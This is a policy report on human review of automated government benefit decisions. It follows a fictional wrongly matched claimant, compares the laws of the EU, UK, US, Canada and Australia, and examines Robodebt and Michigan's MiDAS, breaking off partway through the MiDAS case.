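# Real and Fake Human Fallbacks in Automated Government Decisions

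## What is a human fallback, and what is it for?

Governments use software to decide who receives a benefit, who owes money, whose claim looks fraudulent and whose medical care a public insurer will pay for. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, using rules or a statistical model. It is an *adverse decision* if it refuses, cuts, delays or reclaims something, or places the person under suspicion. The *human fallback* consists of the people, powers and procedures that take over when someone contests an automated decision or when the system fails. Agencies usually promise one, but they may mean anything from a trained official who can restore a payment the same afternoon to a web form that nobody with authority reads.

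### One claimant, from data match to repayment

Ana Ruiz, her agency and the figures in her case are fictional. Ruiz cannot work because of a back injury and receives $820 a month in benefits. The agency's eligibility software belongs to a *vendor*, a private company that builds or runs a system under contract with a government body. One night in March, the software compares the agency's claimants with a file of employer-reported wages. It matches Ruiz with another Ana Ruiz, born in the same year, who earns $2,900 a month in a warehouse. By morning, the system has marked the claimant as over the income limit for the past five months, stopped her benefits and recorded a debt of $4,100 against her.

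Data matching of this kind is routine. The Georgia Department of Human Services' *3500 Computer Matches Overview*, part of the state's food-assistance manual, describes how officials match claimants' Social Security numbers against other agencies' files and flag discrepancies for follow-up and investigation. Ruiz's agency skipped that step, which was the first point at which a person could have stepped in. A caseworker comparing the two women's identity numbers would have rejected the match before any payments stopped. In a similar real case, the US Social Security Administration suspended disability and old-age benefits after matching recipients to other people's property by first and last name alone, according to the advocacy group Justice in Aging. Wage files also contain errors. Larson and Davis, two members of Congress, cited the same administration's finding that commercial payroll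 data could contain material errors in at least 10 percent of cases.

The letter reaches Ruiz nine days later. It contains the new monthly amount (zero), the debt and the words "unreported income", but not the employer's name. The second point at which a person could have stepped in was before the letter went out. An official who read it then might have asked how anyone could answer it, since Ruiz cannot deny holding a job until she knows which one.

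She objects anyway, and what happens next depends on what the agency allows its staff to do. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a written procedure for wage disputes in Universal Credit, a benefit whose monthly amount depends on wages that employers report to the tax authority. Under DWP's *Real Time Information*, a claimant who disputes the reported figure must supply evidence such as wage slips or bank statements. Staff check this evidence against the employer's data. If they use it, they disregard the reported figure so that the same earnings do not count twice. Disputes they cannot resolve go to a specialist support team.

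That procedure makes sense for someone whose employer typed the wrong amount, but it works badly for Ruiz. She has no wage slips from a warehouse where she never worked, and her bank statements prove only that the wages did not reach that account. The useful evidence is the identity number attached to the wage record, which the agency holds and she has never seen. So the third person who could help her, who takes the objection, needs access to the source record more than another document from her.

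The file then goes to the *review team*, the agency staff assigned to decide appeals against automated decisions. A reviewer who can see both identity numbers can settle the matter in 15 minutes, but one who sees only the system's summary, "income $2,900", will probably uphold the stop, because the stop would be correct for that income. Rent falls due in the meantime. Some agencies have a *hold on adverse action*, a rule that a cut, debt or sanction does not take effect until review ends, but Ruiz's agency does not.

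Suppose the reviewer finds for her in late June. Someone still has to enter the new decision, pay the three missed months ($2,460), cancel the debt, call off any collector and make sure the July match does not pair the same two women again. The British minister Opperman (2023), answering a parliamentary question about errors in employers' wage reports, said that when earnings prove wrong the department amends the award and pays what it owes, "with no loss to the claimant". He added that employers now report over 99 percent of employment records in real time. That figure measures how promptly employers report, which was not the problem here, because the warehouse reported its wages promptly and accurately but they belonged to another woman.

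Back payment also doesn't undo some losses. In *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, Pradhan and Liss describe a Tennessee woman who lost her public health insurance after a data transfer merged her family with another. She regained it but became pregnant, with a serious complication, before she could rebook her surgeries.

### In the loop, on appeal, or in the complaints inbox

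Agencies can cite any of three arrangements as proof that a person is involved. The arrangements differ in when the person steps in and what the person can change.

A *human in the loop* checks or approves the software's output before the decision takes effect. For Ruiz, that is the caseworker who might have looked at the match in March. The great advantage of this check is that it happens before any harm is done. But the reviewer may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and a reviewer who sees the error may still be afraid to act on it. The White House collected one such case in 2022, in which hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, the doctors were afraid to override the system.

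Checking every output also takes staff time. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, who said that the government no longer has the resources to do it. Rojas was talking about AI tools in general, and proposed giving them minimal privileges and monitoring the networks continuously. Such monitoring might catch an intruder, but it would not catch a records error such as wages filed under the wrong Ana Ruiz.

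An *appeal* is a claimant's request for a fresh decision by someone with the power to change the first one. Agencies can add other steps before an appeal, so a claimant may spend some time disputing a matter with the department before her appeal begins. For example, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), Universal Credit claimants who dispute their wage data face a further stage in the redress process, separate from a formal decision.

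A *complaint channel* lets people report dissatisfaction but carries no power to change the decision. Ruiz could describe the letter on a feedback form, receive a courteous reply and remain without income. A cluster of complaints may be the first sign of a fault, but a complaint is not an appeal. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets internal rules for federal agencies, also treats the two separately. Its April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI lists three duties: human oversight and intervention, "timely human review and a chance to appeal", and a way for the public to submit feedback, such as a sheet headed "Tell Us About Your Experience". A quick way to classify a contact point is to ask whether the person who receives Ruiz's message can restore the $820.

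### Three jobs, and the people each one needs

Most people think of a human fallback as someone who corrects a single wrong decision. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a Michigan woman who overturned a denial of health coverage with the help of an attorney, who blamed an IT error. The person correcting the decision needs to know the benefit rules, be able to open the records behind the software's output and have the authority to overrule it, though normally only in the case under review.

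A fallback should also reveal errors that affect many people at once. Suppose that the March match paired 600 claimants with strangers, that 45 of them objected, and that reviewers changed the decision in 40 of those cases. The *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is then about 89 percent. But each reviewer has corrected only a few files, so unless somebody compares the 40 cases, the 555 people who never objected will stay cut off. The rate may not be the same for them, because people with a good case may be more likely to object, but it is high enough to justify checking their cases too.

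Finding and correcting a faulty matching rule requires an analyst who can see decisions in bulk, an engineer who can trace the rule in the vendor's system, and an official with the power to suspend it and reopen cases that nobody contested. Someone who reviews single files can at most report the problem. In Florida, a state worker who reviews eligibility decisions testified that the agency had learned in April 2023 of a "glitch" that cut off health coverage for eligible new mothers (Fortune, 2024).

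*Manual takeover* means that staff make the decisions themselves after an agency has switched the system off, withdrawn it or found it unsafe. If Ruiz's agency suspends its software in July, staff must handle every new application, renewal and change of address, and disputed cases become a small part of the work. A handful of expert reviewers cannot handle that many cases. The agency needs many ordinary caseworkers, with written procedures, records they can open without the vendor's software, and authority to pay based on their own findings. DWP has a small-scale version of this for wage data. If an IT failure keeps the data from arriving, staff ask claimants to report their own earnings and may base decisions on those reports. This procedure replaces only one data feed, and the department would need far more to replace the whole payment system.

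### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave an early official statement of the idea in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper with five principles for automated systems. The principles cover systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, including government benefits, even if the technology is as simple as crude name matching.

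The fifth principle is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". It says people should be able to opt out of the automated system where appropriate, and should have "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation process" if the system fails, if it produces an error or if they want to contest its effects. These three triggers roughly match the three jobs of a fallback. The fallback should also be accessible, equitable, "effective" and well maintained. The people who run it should have suitable training, and using it should not burden the public unreasonably.

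In a technical companion, the White House authors spelled out what these adjectives would require:

- Staffing should grow with the stakes of the decision.
- Agencies should test whether people who struggle with the automated system can actually find and use the human route, since they are the likeliest to need it.
- Where a system can cause an immediate financial penalty, help should be available at once or, if possible, before the harm.
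- Staff should have regular training against automation bias, and the fallback should last as long as the system does.
- Agencies should publish the number and type of requests, repeat requests, and mean and maximum waiting times.

The companion's most demanding passage sets out what makes a fallback "effective". A reviewer's new decision must reach every component of the automated system, the agency must undo the consequences of the old decision, and safeguards must help prevent the same error in future. A reviewer who rules for Ruiz in June has met perhaps a third of that standard. As a working example, the companion cites the ballot "curing" laws that at least 24 states had. Under these laws, a voter whose signature an algorithm has wrongly rejected can supply a new signature or other proof and still have the ballot counted.

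The office wrote that the Blueprint was "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and that it created no right a person could enforce in court. Its wording still made its way into requirements for federal agencies, as *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces in detail (Friedler helped write the Blueprint). In October 2023 President Biden ordered OMB to set required practices for agencies, drawing on the Blueprint. The resulting memorandum of March 2024 required agencies to provide human consideration through "a fallback and escalation system", which is nearly the Blueprint's phrase, but added the qualifiers "where practicable" and "if appropriate".

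President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the repeal did not address what agencies had already done under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025. The new version keeps human review and appeal but drops the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to maintain an opt-out, so a claimant may have a right to human review without learning that software played a part. It also excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, which could leave out a simple income match like Ruiz's. Agencies can also create their own exceptions. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the Department of Homeland Security's updated directive allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements if the waiver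 is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

### Four claims to test

The Blueprint describes what a good fallback would achieve but largely leaves open what an agency must have in place to achieve it. Ruiz's case suggests four requirements, though evidence could overturn any of them.

1. The review team must be capable. Its members need the skill to recognise a wrong output, the records to prove it and the power to reverse it. If any official with an "approve" button catches errors about as well, this claim is false.
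2. There must be enough reviewers for the disputes that the system generates. Otherwise the right to review turns into a place in a queue, and Ruiz's savings run out before her turn comes.
3. Deadlines must bind the vendor as well as the agency. This means a *service level*: a measurable standard in a contract, such as a maximum number of days to decide, with a consequence for missing it. The claim fails if vendors hand over records and repair faults just as fast without one.
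4. Staff must have practised manual takeover before they need it. An agency may believe that its people could go back to deciding claims by hand. People who have never done the work, or last did it years ago, may not be able to.

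## What does the law require of a human fallback?

A law on automated decisions can require up to five things of an agency: a human reviewer, reviewer competence, authority for the reviewer to change the outcome, a time limit, and a contingency plan for software failure. Most rules in Europe, North America and Australia provide for a reviewer of some kind, and many give the reviewer authority to change the outcome. Far fewer set a time limit, and the fewest require a contingency plan. Several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026, and some of the most specific wording is still in draft or not yet in force.

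### Article 22 of the GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the article gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

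Benefit agencies normally rely on the third case because they act under statute. In that case, Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, lists human intervention among the safeguards a person should have in every case. But whether someone in Ana Ruiz's position could insist on a human reviewer depends mostly on the law her national parliament passed.

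The word "solely" creates another difficulty, because an agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in 2017 guidelines, which call for human involvement that is "not a token review". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted European guidance that whoever reviews a contested decision needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people what it has done about an Article 22 request within one month, or within three if the request is complex.

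On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a different way around the article in *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a score, and the bank refused a loan. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have treated the score as only a calculation and the bank's refusal as the decision. The case concerned private lending, but the same reasoning should apply to a vendor's fraud score that largely determines whether an agency stops a payment.

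*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company considers part of that explanation a trade secret, it must submit that part to the competent authority or a court, which decides what the person may see. A ruling like this would help Ruiz, whose best evidence is an identity number in a record she has never seen. But she would have to know to ask, and Rijo notes that most people discover an automated decision only by using their right of access to their own data.

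Breaches can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had suspended or permanently deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. Uber is a private company, but its drivers lost income much as claimants do when a benefit stops. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for a finding, and the fine does not repay their lost earnings.

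The same authority has also published guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it put out for consultation in March 2025. The guidance covers the reviewer, the design of the technology, the work process and the governance around it. It identifies time pressure and unclear screens as possible reasons a review is only symbolic. Although it is only guidance, few official texts come so close to treating a reviewer's working conditions as a legal matter.

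### The AI Act, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act (2024) is more explicit about competence. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes public authorities' use of AI to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Three articles bear on the human fallback:

- Article 14 applies to the company that builds the system. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system.
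- Article 26 applies to the agency using it, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".
- Article 86 entitles a person harmed by a decision to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The first two articles require a well-equipped human in the loop and the third gives the claimant information, but none of them creates an appeal. Under Article 86, Ruiz could learn how the software had affected her case and still need national law to get her money back. She might not get even that explanation, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and a wage match may be that kind of software. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software.

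These high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Article 86 is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's classification, so a claimant probably could not use it sooner. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into compliance.

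Article 22 may also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU legislature on July 1, 2026, after disagreement over its content delayed a vote among member states.

### France and Finland put a person at the appeal stage

Because Article 22 leaves so much to national parliaments, some of the clearest rules are in national law. A French agency may automate an ordinary decision if it tells the recipient that it used an algorithm and can explain how the algorithm works. Since 2018, however, French data protection law has barred the administration from deciding an administrative appeal solely by automated processing, so an official must take part in deciding the appeal.

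The rule does not specify how closely that official must examine the case. French law also generally treats two months of silence on an administrative appeal as a rejection. The claimant can then go to court, but she may get there without any sign that a person has opened her file.

Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, amended in 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically only if the person affected can ask for rectification free of charge, and an official has to handle that request. The software must also follow rules that people wrote in advance, and cases needing individual judgement go to an official. This is stronger than a freestanding right to review, because an agency that stops offering human review loses its permission to automate. Finnish law requires authorities to treat rectification requests as urgent but sets no deadline in days.

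### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions using software alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In exchange, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires safeguards: organisations must give people information about the decision and enable them to give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

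Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", but the Act barely explains "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on *profiling*, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can define the term further by regulation and set rules on "how and when" agencies provide the safeguards. The Act does not specify how many reviewers there must be or what skills they need.

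It also sets different standards for different bodies. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, "as soon as reasonably practicable". For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A "reject" button that nobody uses might therefore be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated.

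In its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO explains that a person involved in a decision should review it before it takes effect, have discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement.

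A companion page, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes this *involvement*, which puts a human in the loop before the decision takes effect, from *intervention*, which is close to an appeal and comes afterwards at the person's request. The ICO wants agencies to give the person handling an intervention the original facts, all the relevant data the system used, and any new evidence from the person affected. An agency should also track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. It must act on a request within one month, extendable by two months for complex or multiple requests.

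The ICO says agencies "must" ensure a review that could change the decision and "must" meet the deadline, but it says only that reviewers "should" be suitably trained and qualified and that agencies "should" give them access to the data. A reviewer who could see both women's identity numbers would have helped Ruiz most, but that access falls under the weaker "should."

Her case might not qualify at all. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule set by a human is not making a decision of its own. Its example is a shop's terminal rejecting a type of card the shop does not accept. The ICO does count a system as making a decision if it uses profiling to evaluate a person's entitlement to a benefit. Ruiz's case falls between these examples. Stopping benefits above an income limit applies a fixed rule, but guessing that two records belong to the same woman looks more like an evaluation.

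None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026).

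The American privacy group EPIC objected that the draft leaves a large loophole, because the software could make every meaningful choice while a human presses the button. The ICO's criteria seem to rule out that arrangement. But an agency classifies its own system first, and outsiders may never see how it did so. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

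When a human is genuinely involved in a decision, the claimant loses the Act's safeguards. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the common law can fill this gap. In *Tameside*, the courts ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, but had not found out whether it could manage without the teachers who were threatening not to cooperate. The case established that officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. Huq would extend this duty to AI, so that an official who relies heavily on a recommendation must also ask whether the system is suitable and reliable.

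The argument is plausible, but the duty is fairly weak. Courts mostly let the authority decide what to investigate, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it had learned. Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI. Either way, the claimant has to go to court.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the law "patchy and confused" and warned that gaps would leave some people without redress. It recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. The existing regulator, the ICO, has also been criticised. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports a threat of legal action over thousands of data protection complaints that the ICO allegedly ignored, and criticism that its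 new triage system amounted to a "digital bin". If the criticism is right, people whose agency ignores them may get no further by complaining to the regulator.

### The United States has a federal memorandum and older hearing rights

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (Vought, 2025), sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it to decide eligibility for federal benefits, detect benefit fraud, set benefit penalties or allocate care under public insurance.

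In one respect the memorandum reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK rules that replaced it, which stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so involving an official does not in itself release an agency from the duties. The duties themselves are looser:

- Agencies must offer human review and appeal only "when appropriate", and may adapt an appeals process they already have.
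- They must train the people who operate each system to interpret and act on its output.
- They must have a fail-safe that limits significant harm, though only "when practicable" and consistent with existing practice.
- They must have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly. The memorandum does not require a plan for doing the work without it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

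Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place or switch off the systems that fell short. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any system that did not meet the standard. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact systems. Four others were exempt because the department had moved them back to a pre-deployment stage or retired them.

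Other agencies escaped some duties by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact systems, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management tool. Some of these changes may well be correct, since managing documents is very different from refusing someone benefits. The State Department's updated inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact systems. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, and Commerce had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop. Nor had the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the country's two largest public health insurance programmes. Even a completed inventory shows only that an agency has described an appeal process, not that anyone will respond when a claimant uses it.

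The memorandum also doesn't bind state governments, which decide most claims for food assistance, unemployment benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One state law, Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023), requires an annual public inventory of state agencies' AI systems and an impact assessment before an agency deploys one. These requirements may expose a discriminatory system, but the act doesn't give the people that system harms a right to human review.

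Rules written long before agencies used AI give claimants stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Federal regulations on food assistance require an impartial official who took no part in the original decision, and they give the state 60 days to hold the hearing, decide and notify the household. The Medicaid limit is ordinarily 90 days. These rights apply whether the agency used a crude wage match or a machine-learning model.

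### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, scales its requirements to the harm a decision could do. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, from level I for brief, reversible effects to level IV for irreversible ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must step in at specified points and a human must make the final decision. At every level, departments must tell clients what recourse they have.

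The directive also requires staff to complete training courses at levels III and IV, with recurring training at level IV. At both levels, departments must have contingency plans or backup systems, which most of the other rules don't require. The directive includes rule-based software, so it would cover a Canadian case like Ruiz. Like the OMB memorandum, though, it is an internal instruction to government rather than a statute. It refers only to recourse that other laws already provide, and a department can be slow to provide that recourse without breaching the directive.

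Australia's reforms followed Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged incomes to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain-language notice and published business rules. Australia relies heavily on *merits review*, in which a tribunal reconsiders the whole case and can substitute its own decision. A new Administrative Review Tribunal took over this work in October 2024.

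*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) tests the reformed system against a hypothetical flawed scheme. It finds that people again have adequate ways to correct their own cases, but that the reforms do too little to prevent or respond to systemic harm. In Ruiz's agency, that would mean correcting the 40 files whose owners objected successfully while leaving the matching rule in place for the 555 people who never complained.

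### Staffing, deadlines and practice

| Rule | Human reviewer | Competence | Authority to change outcome | Time limit | Contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | For contract or consent; otherwise national law decides | In guidelines | In guidelines | One month, or three if complex | No |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | In the loop only | Yes | Yes | No | Ability to stop the system |
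| France, appeals bar | On appeal | No | Yes | Two months' silence means rejection | No |
| Finland, rectification rule | On request | No | Yes | "Urgent" | No |
| UK, Article 22C | On request | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | One month, or three if complex | No |
| US, M-25-21 | "When appropriate" | Operator training | Through an appeal | "Timely" | Fail-safe "when practicable" |
| US food-assistance hearings | On appeal | Impartial official | Yes | 60 days | No |
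| Canada's directive | Final decision at levels III and IV | Training from level III | Yes, at levels III and IV | No | At levels III and IV |
| Australia, merits review | On appeal | Tribunal members | Yes | No fixed limit | No |

None of these rules sets a minimum number of reviewers or requires an agency to calculate one from the disputes it expects. The AI Act's requirement of "necessary support" comes closest, but Article 26 also preserves an agency's freedom to organise its own resources. A time limit can indirectly require an agency to have more reviewers, but only if somebody enforces it. For example, an agency that receives 4,000 objections a month and must answer each one within a month cannot comply with only four reviewers. Words such as "timely" and "urgent" are too vague to enforce easily. The firm limits apply to the agency, so a vendor that takes seven weeks to produce a record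 does not breach them.

The rules require staff to be trained to understand the software and question its output, but not to practice deciding claims without it. Canada's departments must have a contingency plan, but that requirement doesn't show that anyone has tried the plan.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests that one cause is that lawmakers and agencies tend to assume a person added to a system will notice its errors and feel free to overrule it. According to the paper, regulations based on such simple assumptions may create duties that are unclear or lack detail. Lawmakers who expect any official to catch the mistakes have little reason to ask how many files that official handles in a day.

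A reasonable defence of this brevity is that general rules have to fit very different agencies. The same OMB memorandum governs a Labor Department tool that removes personal information from documents and Veterans Affairs tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. No single ratio of reviewers to decisions would suit both. The right number of reviewers also depends on the error rate, the stakes and how many people object, which the agency knows better than a legislature does. Detailed rules can also go out of date, which may be why the UK Act lets ministers add requirements later.

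This defence is a good argument against a fixed headcount but a weak one against a deadline. The GDPR's one-month limit applies to both corner shops and national tax authorities, and the 60-day limit on food-assistance hearings applies in every US state. Canada's four levels show that a general rule can also require more of an agency when the stakes are higher. A legislature could require each agency to calculate its own staffing figure, publish it and report whether it was met. US agencies already have to publish summaries of the safeguards they waive, so requiring them to publish similar information about reviewers and waiting times would not be a large change.

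## What does a token complaint channel look like in practice?

Agencies rarely leave people with no way to object. In each of the three cases below, a claimant could contest the decision, and the file could eventually reach someone outside the agency. For most people, though, these formal appeals worked more like complaint channels, which accept objections without changing decisions.

### Robodebt: the department lost and carried on

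Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the department used the tax office's annual figures. Its software estimated fortnightly earnings by *income averaging*, which divided a year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as the amount the person had earned every fortnight.

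Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Australia's financial year starts in July, so averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She had truthfully told the department that she earned nothing in the last 13, so the software treats A$13,000 as undeclared income and calculates a debt. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay never changes, and Carney points out that the government already held data contradicting the assumption of constant pay.

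She could dispute the figure online, but only by showing what she had earned each fortnight, which might mean finding five-year-old payslips from an employer that had since closed. Normally a government that claims a debt has to prove it. Carney lists both this reversal of the burden of proof and the averaging itself among the scheme's legal faults, and concludes that the department had no evidence that could support the debts. The fictional Ana Ruiz had the same problem when her agency asked her to prove she had never held a certain job.

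Many people never disputed their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department had markers on some files that should have kept vulnerable people out of the scheme or got them extra help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. The department passed some debts to private collection agencies, which had an incentive to mention every enforcement power that could be used against people who didn't pay.

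Those who persisted could ask the department to review the debt and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which Australia replaced in 2024. This was a real appeal because a tribunal member could examine the calculation, hear the claimant's evidence and set the debt aside. Members, including Carney, did so repeatedly. Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, told Parliament that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016, and that the government's initial legal advice had been that the scheme did not comply with the legislation. Shorten was a minister criticising the previous government, but the Royal Commission's findings support him on the tribunal.

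The department had two honest options: accept the tribunal's reasoning and stop averaging, or appeal to the tribunal's second tier for a more authoritative answer. It did neither. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. An appeal would have made the cases public. By accepting each loss in private, officials avoided publicity about what the tribunal was deciding and how often.

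An agency does not have to rewrite its policy after losing one case, since a first-tier ruling settles only that dispute and another tribunal member might decide differently. But this reason for keeping the policy gets weaker each time the agency loses on the same point. Each successful claimant had her debt removed, while the software kept applying the same calculation to everyone else.

Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, APRA notes, but the government persisted until November 2019, more than two years after Carney's rulings. It then announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The same month, in *Amato*, a case brought by one recipient, the Federal Court made an order that treated such a debt decision as legally irrational.

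A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about government, so the official complaint channel had failed along with the appeal. In its response, the Australian Government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. It accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, including several meant to prevent officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again.

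The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's count. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$3,300 per person. An earlier settlement of A$112 million and a 2025 settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, bring the total to about A$2.4 billion.

### MiDAS: a fraud finding that people could miss

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency then hired several vendors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The trade magazine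 Government Technology reported that MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, including some cases dating back to 2007.

One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. The agency spread the wages an employer had reported for a three-month quarter evenly across the weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight when he was rightly claiming benefits. In Australia the result was a debt, but in Michigan it was a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the agency decided he had wrongly received $1,000, he could owe $5,000 in total.

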